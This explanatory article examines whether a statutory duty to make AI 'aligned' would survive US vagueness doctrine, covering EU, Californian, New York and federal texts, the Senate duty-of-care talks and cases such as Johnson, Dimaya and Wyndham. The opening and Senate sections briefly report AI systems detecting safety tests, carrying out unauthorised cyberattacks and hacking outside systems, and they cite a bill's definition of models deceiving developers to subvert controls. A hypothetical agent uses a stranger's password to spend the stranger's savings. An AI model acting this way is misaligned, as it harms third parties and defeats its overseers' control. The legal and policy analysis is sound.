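# Would a legal duty to make AI "aligned" be too vague to enforce?

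## What would a legal duty to make AI "aligned" say?

An AI system is aligned when its goals and behaviour match what some chosen people, instructions or values call for. Engineers need a word for this because they train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. The system produces outputs, people or other AI systems rate them against specifications usually written by the developer, and repeated adjustment pushes the system towards better ratings. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure and judge its results mixed, because trained systems still produce untrue statements, leak private information and sometimes recognise when they are being tested for safety. The gap between what a developer wanted and what a system does matters more once systems act on their own. By December 2026, frontier (most advanced)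 models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026).

Somebody also has to decide what the system should be aligned with. Kolt and colleagues call this the normative problem of alignment and distinguish it from the technical problem of making a system comply. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter that will frighten a tenant into moving out. A system aligned with its user writes the letter. One aligned with its developer's published policy may refuse, and one aligned with the interests of everybody concerned has to weigh the tenant's interests against the landlord's. Companies mostly make this choice now. According to Kolt and colleagues, most techniques train systems to follow company-written policies or to satisfy individual users' preferences. Other researchers have drawn principles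 from public deliberation or from ratings by demographically varied groups. The word "aligned" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what the system must be aligned with, and experts don't agree on the answer or on how to test for it.

### A sample clause and two alternatives

A legislature that wanted to make alignment compulsory could do it in one sentence:

> A developer shall ensure that its AI system is aligned with human values.

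This sample clause is an invented example, not taken from any statute or bill, for trying out the tests that courts apply to vague laws. It specifies what AI must be aligned with, but only in a phrase as broad as "human values", and it defines neither term. The verb "ensure" also creates what lawyers would call an outcome duty, meaning that a developer breaks the law if it doesn't achieve the result, whatever effort it made.

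Legislators can also pursue a similar aim by requiring either reasonable steps to prevent a harm (a duty of care) or specific listed acts (a process duty). The drafts below are also invented.

| Form | One-sentence draft | What an authority would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome duty | "A developer shall ensure that its AI system is aligned with human values." | The system is not aligned |
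| Duty of care | "A developer shall take reasonable steps to prevent its AI system from causing serious harm by acting against its operator's instructions." | The developer's steps fell short of reasonable ones |
| Process duty | "A developer shall test its AI system for deception before release, publish the results, and report every serious incident within 15 days." | The developer left out a listed act |

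The three duties would treat the same incident differently. A customer might tell an AI system to book a flight using only the customer's own accounts, and the system might find a stranger's password in a shared folder, log in and spend the stranger's savings on the ticket. Under the outcome duty, the authority has to establish that the theft went against human values, which few people would dispute, and the developer's diligence is irrelevant. Under the duty of care, the authority has to examine the developer's testing and safeguards and persuade a court that a careful developer would have done more. Under the process duty, the theft alone is not a breach, but the developer breaks the law if it skipped the test, withheld the results or missed the reporting deadline.

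A terminally ill adult might instead ask the same system about assisted dying and get an accurate, sympathetic answer. Some people would call that answer humane and others a grave wrong, and the developer can't tell from the sample clause which view the regulator will take. The process duty avoids this problem, but a developer could comply with it fully and still release a system that empties strangers' bank accounts, which is presumably what the legislature wanted to prevent.

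### How close real texts come

The word "alignment" appears in a recital of the AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence. Recitals are numbered paragraphs in which the legislature gives its reasons before the binding articles begin. *Recital 110* lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the systemic risks, the large-scale harms that general-purpose AI models could cause.

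The phrase differs substantially from the sample clause. It names a risk to pay attention to, and the recital attributes the list to "international approaches", so the legislature was partly passing on other people's concerns. It also refers to human intent, while the sample clause refers to human values. A model that does exactly what a poisoner wants matches a human intent, so the recital lists deliberate misuse alongside control problems.

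Recitals also do not bind on their own, though courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, according to an independent guide to the Act, *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. An authority could cite Recital 110 to support treating an operator's loss of control over a model as a systemic risk, but it could not fine a company for breaching the recital. The binding duties are in the articles, and for the models in question they aim at identifying and mitigating systemic risks, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* sets out. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but Recital 110 keeps its original wording, according to a copy checked against the consolidated text, *Recital 110*.

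California and New York have taken a different route, passing laws that borrow their standard from criminal law. Kolt and colleagues point out that California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education, both refer to the risk of a model doing things that "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did them. A developer can look up what theft is in a way it can't look up human values.

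Kolt and colleagues would go further and design AI systems to obey the legal rules that would bind a human in the same position. They present this as a minimum standard for good behaviour, separate from regulating the companies. A legislature could still define "aligned" as "law-abiding". It would then have to decide which country's law and which areas of law count, how the system should interpret them, and how much assurance of compliance is enough. Kolt and colleagues list all of these as open design choices. They also warn that legal concepts made for humans, such as criminal intent, may not suit AI systems. Whether an act is theft, for example, ordinarily depends on what the person intended.

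The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, is an example of a process duty. It would require developers of the most advanced models to produce model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with tiers of requirements based on the developer's size, according to the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases. The bill addresses misalignment through its definition of a "critical safety incident". According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the term covers loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a designed evaluation and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. An engineer could look for these symptoms in a log, although people could dispute what counts as "materially" higher. The bill would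 also leave some details to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks.

A text that orders developers to align their systems is harder to find. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August by the law firm Steptoe, lists no such duty in its summaries of civil-liberties and consumer-protection bills, which cover subjects such as deepfakes, fraud, election advertising and copyright. Its entries on developers include age checks for chatbots and limits on chip exports. One bill, from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a law under which the government approves AI products before release, taking into account safety, health, privacy and civil rights. That would be a powerful control over AI,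 but the bill contains no general duty to align it.

This is weak evidence that no alignment mandate exists. Steptoe calls its tracker selective, a two-line summary can leave out a clause, and the tracker covers neither American state legislatures nor other countries. The EU, California, New York and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all had misbehaving AI systems in mind, but the passages described here refer to risks, crimes and incidents, and none requires a developer to align its system with human values.

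### The Senate's duty of care

Congress came closest to a broad duty on developers in 2026 in private talks. Two Senate aides told Reuters on 11 September that negotiators were considering a "duty of care" (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). Companies with the most advanced models would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, and states could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

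Three days later, Rozen's second report, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), described how the duty would be enforced. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test the product. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The negotiators had published no text, as Stan noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), so nobody outside the talks could check.

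It is unclear how much of alignment such a duty would have covered. Cruz said he aimed to address catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, and one aide gave the example of a bad actor using AI to design a weapon. A model that helps with that is obeying its user. But the talks took place amid reports of AI agents departing from human instructions and hacking outside systems, which is misalignment in the plainest sense. A duty to prevent catastrophe could cover both kinds of case without covering a system that lies to its users about small things.

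The talks then stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that Cruz and Klobuchar had both ruled out committee action before the November election. Cruz said that the two parties had no agreement on the bill and that any markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a text, would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress. President Trump had already suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own framework, which included a role for federal testing (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026).

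Since the election, attention has moved to the next Congress, which the Democrats will control. Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026). In a letter of 19 November, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) asked the next majority leader for a plan on the first day, with outside evaluation of models, measures against cyber and biological risks, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. The letter mentions neither a duty of care nor alignment. In early December 2026, the duty of care was left over from stalled negotiations, and whatever replaces it could take any of the three forms.

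### The legal vocabulary

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, specifies in advance what is allowed. A standard states a general quality, such as a reasonable speed, and somebody judges afterwards whether the conduct met it. A rule is easier to follow but can fail to serve its purpose, since a driver doing 99 in thick fog complies with the limit. In the drafts above, the fifteen-day deadline is a rule, while "reasonable steps" and "aligned with human values" are standards. Judges have spent generations applying "reasonable" to drivers, doctors and manufacturers, but they have no such experience with "aligned".

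Standards usually rest on open-textured terms, which clearly apply to some cases but have no settled answer for others. The standard example, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban plainly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers bicycles or toy cars. Almost every statute contains terms like this, so open texture alone cannot make a law invalid. Problems arise when a term has hardly any clear cases, or when people disagree about what those cases are.

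The sample clause could carry a civil or a criminal penalty, and courts in the United States and Europe expect more precision from a criminal law. A civil penalty is typically a sum of money that an agency or court imposes without convicting anyone of a crime. A criminal penalty follows a conviction, can include prison, and in the United States requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

A developer that thinks the clause is too vague can bring a facial challenge, arguing that the law is invalid as written, often before anyone has enforced it. A win can stop the law from being enforced against anyone. The developer can instead bring an as-applied challenge, arguing only that the government may not use the law against it on these facts. The company whose system stole a stranger's savings would have a poor as-applied case because it could hardly claim surprise, while the company fined over the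 answer on assisted dying would have a much better one.

So the wording of a duty can decide whether it has any effect. An American court may refuse to enforce a law that people cannot understand, and an EU court may annul an EU measure that breaches the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear, precise and foreseeable in their effects. A vague duty can also fail without a court ruling. A regulator may never bring a case if it doubts it could prove that a system is not "aligned with human values", and developers who notice this will carry on as before.

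## How do US courts decide that a law is too vague to enforce?

Courts derive the rule against vague laws from the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which forbid the federal government and the states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Under this rule, called the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a law violates due process if the people bound by it can't tell what it forbids or requires (a lack of fair notice), or if it sets so little of a standard that officials can act on their own views (arbitrary enforcement).

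A court can find a law too vague either because it doesn't tell people what it requires or because it doesn't guide the officials who enforce it. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the US Supreme Court called these two concerns "connected but discrete". They usually occur together, because wording that is unclear to citizens tends to be unclear to the police too. But an ordinance requiring pedestrians to leave a street whenever a police officer orders them to would be easy to obey, even though it would give the officer no guidance on when to issue the order.

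### Fair notice

The best-known wording of the notice test comes from *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926). Oklahoma required firms with state contracts to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality". A firm that paid less risked a fine of $50 to $500, or three to six months in prison for those responsible, and each day counted as a new offence. General Construction was building bridges near Cleveland, Oklahoma, and paid some labourers $3.20 a day. The state's labour commissioner told the company the current rate was $3.60, although his survey of local employers had found daily wages from $3.00 to $4.05.

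The Supreme Court found two parts of the phrase uncertain. Pay varied with the job, the worker and the date, so there was no single "current rate", and the law didn't specify whether an employer had to match the lowest rate, the highest or the average. It was also unclear where the "locality" ended. An Oklahoma court had defined it as the "neighborhood", which the justices thought just as elastic. They wrote that a law violates due process when people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application".

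A law can be clear and still hard to enforce. The Court explained in *Fox* that a rule is vague when it is unclear which fact the government has to prove, not when a known fact is hard to prove. A speed limit on a road with no cameras is hard to enforce, but it isn't vague, because the government clearly has to prove the driver's speed.

*Fox* also shows how a regulator can take away notice it gave earlier. Federal law bans "obscene, indecent, or profane" language on the air, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces the ban. In 2001 the FCC published guidance telling broadcasters that a remark or image was less likely to count as indecent if it was brief. In 2002 and 2003 two celebrities swore during live awards shows on Fox, and ABC broadcast a police drama showing an actress's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. In 2004, in a case about a different network, the FCC decided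 that even a single swear word could be indecent. It applied this new reading to the earlier broadcasts and fined ABC and its affiliated stations nearly $1.24 million.

The Supreme Court set aside the FCC's orders because neither network could have known at the time that such brief material was punishable. The FCC had earlier described 30 seconds of nude buttocks as "very brief" and taken no action against the broadcast. In this case, it declined to fine Fox and promised not to hold the swearing against it later, but the Court refused to make a company depend on a regulator's goodwill. The ruling left the indecency law in place and allowed the FCC to adopt a stricter policy for future broadcasts, as long as it announced the policy first.

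### Arbitrary enforcement

Police in Jacksonville, Florida, used a vagrancy ordinance to arrest "vagabonds", "common night walkers" and several other kinds of people. Officers stopped two white women and two black men who were driving from a restaurant to a nightclub, and charged all four with "prowling by auto". The officers denied that race played any part. They said the car had stopped near a used-car lot with a history of break-ins, though they had no evidence of a break-in that night. Officers also charged a man with loitering for standing in a driveway, and later admitted that he stood there only because they had ordered him to.

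In *Papachristou et al. v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Supreme Court reversed these convictions and held the ordinance void on both grounds. It gave no fair notice because it covered things that innocent people do, such as going for a walk when they can't sleep. It also gave the police almost unlimited discretion, which the Court expected them to use against poor people, nonconformists and anybody else they disliked.

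A few months later, the Court explained in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) that such discretion is a problem because a vague law leaves "basic policy matters" to police officers, judges and juries, who decide them case by case according to their own views. On this reasoning, a vague law is objectionable even if every officer is honest, because the legislature has left its own job to others.

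*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) ranked the two grounds, describing the need for minimal enforcement guidelines as a more important part of the vagueness doctrine than notice. California required people loitering or wandering to give the police "credible and reliable" identification on request. Under this law, officers stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years, but prosecutors charged him only twice and convicted him once. The state's lawyers conceded in court that a suspect broke the law unless the officer was satisfied. One officer might accept a name and address from a jogger without papers, while another might question him about his route. The Court held that the law set no standard for what a suspect had to do.

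### How much clarity the Constitution requires

Courts decide how precise a law must be using the framework from *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982). Hoffman Estates, a village in Illinois, required a $150 licence to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold items such as pipes and rolling papers, sued to have the ordinance struck down instead of applying for a licence. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance and gave several reasons why some laws need less precision than others.

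| Feature of the law | Clarity required | The Court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Civil instead of criminal penalty | Less | A misunderstanding has milder consequences |
| Regulation of business | Less | The subject is often narrower, and companies can read the law before they act or ask the regulator what it means |
| Knowledge requirement | Less | A person who meant to do the forbidden thing has less reason to complain of surprise |
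| Threat to speech or other constitutional rights | More | Uncertainty discourages people from using those rights |

The Court called the threat to constitutional rights "perhaps the most important factor" but gave no formula for weighing the four factors against each other. That leaves room for argument, because a law can easily have features that point in opposite directions. For example, a rule on what companies may publish regulates both business and speech. In *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, the legal scholar Rice describes the framework as a series of blunt categories.

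A law's category also depends on more than the label the legislature chooses. The village's ordinance carried only fines, of $10 to $500, so its penalty was nominally civil. But the village admitted that the ordinance was "quasi-criminal", and the Court noted that it carried a stigma, because customers had to sign a register open to the police and few shops would want to advertise themselves as sellers of drug equipment. The Court therefore tested the ordinance as strictly as a criminal law might require, and it still passed.

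The ordinance passed because it clearly applied to Flipside's own conduct. The local police chief testified that he had never seen a roach clip used except to smoke cannabis. The shop had also displayed *Marijuana Grower's Guide* and similar books near its pipes and coloured rolling papers. The Court considered "marketed for use" the clearer half of the ordinance because a shopkeeper can hardly market an item for a purpose without intending it. The knowledge requirement helped here because drug use is a definite thing to intend. It would have helped less if the ordinance had banned items "marketed for improper use", since a shopkeeper who doesn't know what "improper" means can't know whether he intends it.

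The evidence on enforcement was worse for the village. The attorney who drafted the ordinance, the village president and the police chief gave confused testimony about which items it covered, and they planned to rely heavily on the judgment of individual officers. This might have invalidated a loitering ordinance. But this was a business regulation that nobody had yet enforced, so the Court treated fair warning as the main question and was willing to wait for actual abuses. The emphasis was different a year later in *Kolender*, which concerned a criminal law that the police were already using against people on the street.

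### Value words that fell and value words that stood

The Supreme Court has struck down some laws that rely on value words, such as "unjust" or "annoying", and upheld others. In *Connally*, it admitted that the line between the two groups is sometimes hard to state.

During the First World War, Congress tried to control prices through the Food Control Act, which it amended in 1919 to punish anyone who made an "unjust or unreasonable" charge for necessities. Prosecutors used it against a grocer over the price of sugar. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co* (1921), the Supreme Court held that the clause set no ascertainable standard of guilt. A seller could not tell whether a fair price meant his costs plus a normal profit, last year's price, or whatever a jury thought families could afford. One justice disputed this reasoning in a separate opinion in a companion case, arguing that "excessive"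 prices could be measured against fair market value, which people use in everyday dealings and courts had long applied.

Fifty years later the Court considered an ordinance in Cincinnati, Ohio, that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and behave in a manner "annoying to persons passing by". The penalty was a fine of up to $50, up to 30 days in jail, or both. Ohio's highest court had upheld the ordinance, reasoning that everybody knows what "annoying" means and citing synonyms such as "vex" and "irritate". It said that the test did not depend on how sensitive each complainant was, but it never explained whose sensitivity did matter.

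The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), and its reasoning shows when a value word is too vague to enforce. The Court wrote that a legislature may impose a standard that is "imprecise but comprehensible", but that the ordinance specified no standard at all. Things that annoy one person don't annoy another, so whether someone had committed a crime could depend entirely on which police officer was present. The ordinance also threatened the right of assembly, since people often find a demonstration annoying because they dislike its message.

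In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, was too vague to enforce as a criminal law. The Act makes it a crime to restrain trade, and the Court had recently read it to cover only undue restraints. Turpentine traders charged under the Act objected that no one could know in advance how much restraint was too much. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that the law often makes a person's fate depend on estimating correctly "some matter of degree". For instance, whether a killing is murder or manslaughter can depend on how dangerous the killer's conduct was under the circumstances known to him.

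In *Connally*, the Court explained that broad wording had survived when it had a technical meaning known to the people it governed, when the common law (law built up through judges' decisions) had given it a settled meaning, or when the subject of the law supplied some other standard. "Undue" is by itself no more precise than "unjust," but judges had decided cases on "undue restraint of trade" for generations, so a trader could compare his agreement with the ones they had condemned. People had nothing comparable to help them judge what counted as a just price for sugar or an annoying gathering.

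A word that is too vague in one law can therefore be clear enough in another, depending on context. In *United States v. National Dairy Products* (1963), the Court refused to strike down a ban on selling at "unreasonably low prices" to destroy a competitor. According to the dissent in *Coates*, the justices thought the law gave sellers adequate notice that sales below cost were illegal. The Court had found "unreasonable" prices too vague in 1921, but in the 1963 case the seller could check his price against his own costs, and the prosecution had to prove that he meant to destroy a competitor.

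A law can be too vague if it requires people to estimate something that doesn't exist. In *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914), a year after *Nash*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a state antitrust law that made sellers work out what their goods would have been worth under hypothetical market conditions. The Court accepted that a business may have to judge whether a restraint of trade is undue, since that at least concerns an agreement it has actually made, but a business estimating a price in an imaginary market has nothing to examine.

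### Johnson and the imaginary crime

A century later, in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law, the Armed Career Criminal Act, because of the same problem. The Act sets a minimum of 15 years in prison for certain people who illegally possess a gun after three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or a serious drug offence. It named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies. It also included a catch-all, known as the residual clause, for any other felony involving conduct that presents a "serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

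One of Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and his sentence depended on whether that crime fell under the residual clause. Under the Court's precedents, a judge had to ignore what the offender had actually done and assess the crime as a category. This meant imagining the "ordinary case" of the crime and then deciding whether that imaginary case was dangerous enough.

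Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, found that judges had no reliable way to carry out the first step. For example, some people tamper with witnesses by offering a bribe and others by threatening violence, so a judge's estimate of the physical danger depends on which one the judge pictures. The Act didn't specify whether judges should consult statistics, expert witnesses or their own instincts.

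The second step had no threshold, because the residual clause required a "serious potential risk" but didn't define how much risk that was. The four named crimes were little help because they differ so much in how dangerous they are. Scalia objected to the combination of the two uncertainties, because a judge had to compare an unknown amount of danger with an unknown limit. The Court had already tried to settle the clause's meaning in four earlier cases, using different tests. Lower courts continued to disagree, which the majority treated as evidence that the clause had no workable meaning.

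The government warned that this reasoning would endanger dozens of other laws that use phrases such as "substantial risk". Scalia answered that most of those laws require judging the risk created by what a particular person actually did. A jury can consider a driver's speed, the weather and the number of pedestrians and decide whether the driver was reckless, even though "reckless" is a matter of degree. He cited *Nash* for this point.

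### Dimaya and the separation of powers

*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended *Johnson* to immigration law. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident from the Philippines with two burglary convictions, for committing a "crime of violence". The definition covered any felony that by its nature involved a "substantial risk" that the offender would use physical force. The Supreme Court voted five to four to hold the definition void because judges again had to imagine the ordinary case of a crime and compare it with an unspecified level of risk.

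Justice Neil Gorsuch supplied the fifth vote and wrote separately that vague laws violate the separation of powers as well as the right to fair notice. The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, where many elected representatives must agree in public before they restrict anybody's liberty. If Congress passes a law with no definite content, prosecutors and judges have to supply the content afterwards, and voters can't easily hold either group responsible. Legislators might even prefer this, because they could take credit for acting against a problem and leave the unpopular choices to others.

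The argument has a long history. In *United States v. Reese* (1876), which *Kolender* cites as a root of the rule on minimal guidelines, the Supreme Court warned against letting a legislature "set a net large enough to catch all possible offenders" and leaving judges to decide whom to release. Gorsuch cited an older example, an English law against stealing "sheep, or other cattle". "Cattle" then covered many kinds of animal, so judges applied the law only to sheep, and Parliament had to pass a new one naming bulls, cows and oxen. In his view, judges should decline to guess what a vague law covers and leave the choice to the legislature.

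Gorsuch also questioned the lower standard for civil laws in *Hoffman Estates*. Four of his colleagues applied the strict criminal standard to Dimaya because deportation is an especially severe penalty. Gorsuch would have extended that standard beyond deportation, because civil penalties can include ruinous fines and the loss of a professional licence, while some crimes carry only a small fine. A majority of the Court has not adopted that view. But in *United States v. Davis* (2019), his majority opinion struck down another definition of a violent crime and based the vagueness doctrine on both due process and the separation of powers.

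Justice Clarence Thomas doubts that the doctrine should exist in its current form. In *Johnson* and again in his *Dimaya* dissent, he argued that the people who adopted the Due Process Clause did not expect courts to strike down statutes for vagueness. Early judges read unclear criminal laws narrowly in favour of the accused, one case at a time, and left the laws in place. According to Thomas, the Court first used the Due Process Clause to nullify a vague law in *International Harvester*, in 1914, when the justices were also using the clause to block economic regulation they disliked. If his view prevailed, a defendant could still escape punishment if the law didn't clearly cover his conduct, but nobody could have the whole law declared void for vagueness.

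### Attacking a law as written

In practice, much depends on whether a company can challenge a law before anyone enforces it. Technology firms usually try, as the trade association NetChoice did in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a facial challenge like this is hard to win if the law doesn't affect constitutional rights. The challenger has to show that the law is vague "in all of its applications", and somebody whose conduct the law plainly covers can't argue that it is vague for others. Flipside lost because the ordinance plainly covered the roach clips it sold, even if it was unclear about ordinary pipes.

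Read literally, that rule would save almost any law. Justice Byron White argued in his *Coates* dissent that the Cincinnati ordinance should survive a facial challenge because it had some clear applications, since any reasonable person knows that assaulting passers-by will annoy them. The majority struck it down anyway. In *Kolender*, the Court explained that criminal laws must meet a higher standard and that it had sometimes struck one down on its face even though it could have had a valid use. The Court followed the same approach in *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), when it invalidated an ordinance against loitering by street gangs. Three of the justices relied partly on the ordinance being a criminal law with no knowledge requirement.

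In *Johnson*, the Court rejected the literal rule more broadly. Justice Scalia noted that the Court had struck down a law against unreasonable prices, though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely violate it, and a law against annoying conduct, though spitting in someone's face surely would. A few obvious violations therefore can't save a law that has no standard for the rest. But *Johnson* concerned prison sentences and did not overrule *Hoffman Estates*, so a company challenging a purely civil business regulation has a less certain argument than a criminal defendant would.

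### Saving a law by reading it narrowly

A court that finds a law unclear will first look for a narrower meaning that makes it clear enough. In *Grayned*, a court had fined Richard Grayned $25 after a demonstration beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, prompted by black students' complaints about their treatment there. The ordinance banned wilfully making a noise or diversion that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session. The words "tends to disturb" troubled the US Supreme Court, since almost any noise might tend to disturb somebody. But the Illinois Supreme Court had earlier read a similar Chicago law to require an imminent threat of violence. The justices concluded that the Illinois court would limit the Rockford ordinance to actual or imminent disruption of school activities, and they upheld it on that basis, though they called the question close.

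The federal judges had to predict what the Illinois court would do because federal courts have no authority to rewrite state laws. State judges and officials can give a law a narrower meaning. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court noted that an agency's regulations will often be enough to clarify an economic law. But the clarification has to add something definite. California's courts had defined "credible and reliable" identification as carrying "reasonable assurance" that it was authentic, and in *Kolender* the Supreme Court found that this still left the decision to the officer.

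Federal judges can narrow a vague Act of Congress themselves. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, challenged a law against schemes to deprive others of the "intangible right of honest services", a phrase that could cover anything from bribery to an employee lying about being ill. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited the law to bribes and kickbacks. Scalia, joined by Thomas and Justice Anthony Kennedy, objected that the majority had invented a new crime to save the law. The majority replied that bribes and kickbacks had been at the core of earlier prosecutions for decades, so it could keep that core and discard the rest.

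## How did US courts treat broad technology duties before the AI laws?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress adopted that wording in 1938, and "unfair" looks no more precise than the ban on "unjust" prices that the Supreme Court found too vague in 1921. Since 2005, the FTC has nevertheless used its ban against companies that it accused of failing to protect customers' data from hackers. The vast majority settled, but the hotel company Wyndham Worldwide contested its case, arguing that nobody had told it how much security the law required.

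### Wyndham and "unfair" security

Hackers broke into Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. The first time, they guessed logins and passwords until they got into an administrator's account, then sent data from more than 500,000 accounts to a domain in Russia. Wyndham didn't notice the second break-in for about two months, although the hackers had reused malware from the first. It learned of the third from a credit card company whose customers had complained. The FTC said the break-ins affected more than 619,000 customers and led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges.

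The FTC blamed Wyndham's security. Hotels using the brand stored card details in readable text. At least one hotel used "micros" as both the username and the password for a system made by a company called Micros. Another hotel ran an operating system that had gone more than three years without a security update.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Wyndham asked for the case to be dismissed, so the judges had to assume at that stage that the FTC's allegations were true. Judge Ambro, writing for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that security failures like these could be unfair and that Wyndham had fair notice of this. The court didn't decide whether Wyndham had broken the law.

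Wyndham argued that it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security measures the FTC required. Courts apply this demanding standard of fair notice when they defer to an agency's reading of a rule. A company couldn't predict that reading just by studying the text, because the agency could choose any reasonable reading, including a stricter one than judges would choose, and could change it when a new president took office. The Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes in 2024.

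But Wyndham had also insisted, seven times by Judge Ambro's count, that the FTC had issued no interpretation that deserved deference. The Third Circuit accepted that position, so judges would interpret the statute themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. The outcome therefore depended partly on Wyndham's own litigation strategy, and the court left open how much notice a company should get if judges did defer to the FTC's interpretation.

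A civil law that regulates business and doesn't threaten constitutional rights gives too little notice only if it is "so vague as to be 'no rule or standard at all'". The ban on unfair practices passed this test because Congress had added a definition in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Judge Ambro admitted that this was "far from precise", but it showed companies that they had to compare costs and benefits. A hotel chain such as Wyndham can estimate how likely a break-in is, how much its customers would lose, and what better security would cost. Some cases will be close, but Wyndham had enough notice because it could reasonably foresee that a court *might* find its conduct unfair.

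After the first break-in, Wyndham knew that hackers could get in. After the second, Ambro wrote, it should have been "painfully clear" that a court could find its security inadequate. The FTC also accused Wyndham of lacking basic protections, such as any firewall at critical points in its network, rather than just having weak ones. A company with a mediocre firewall and a single break-in would have a better argument that it lacked fair warning.

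The ruling also addresses only fair notice, one of the two grounds for finding a law vague. Wyndham raised the other ground, arbitrary enforcement, in just a few sentences of a reply brief, and the court declined to treat them as a serious argument. *Wyndham* is therefore good authority that a broad technology duty can give fair notice, but it doesn't settle whether such a duty gives regulators too much discretion.

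### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

LabMD was a medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager had set her documents folder to be shared, which exposed a 1,718-page file containing the names, birth dates, social security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security firm, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to get the file.

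The FTC alleged that LabMD's security as a whole was unreasonable and therefore unfair, though it could have based its case on LimeWire alone. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC hadn't shown that the failures had caused or were likely to cause substantial injury. In 2016 the FTC's commissioners overruled him and ordered LabMD, which had stopped operating by then, to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The programme had to include safeguards appropriate to the company's size and activities and the sensitivity of the data. The order was to last at least 20 years.

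Another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, set the order aside. Judge Tjoflat's opinion in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, and held only that the order was too vague to enforce. The law firm commentary *The Devil Is in the Details* (Orrick, 2018) noted that the two sides had spent just six pages of their briefs on this question. Because the court never ruled on whether the statute itself was vague, the case is not a precedent for striking down a statute that requires "reasonable" security.

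An order has to be more specific than a statute because it comes later in the process. A company accused of breaking a statute gets a hearing on what the statute required. If it loses and receives an order, the next hearing is only about whether it obeyed. The penalty for disobeying an FTC order could be as much as $41,484 per violation, or per day for a continuing violation. If a court has issued the order as an injunction, the judge can instead punish the company for contempt of court, but the FTC must prove disobedience by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

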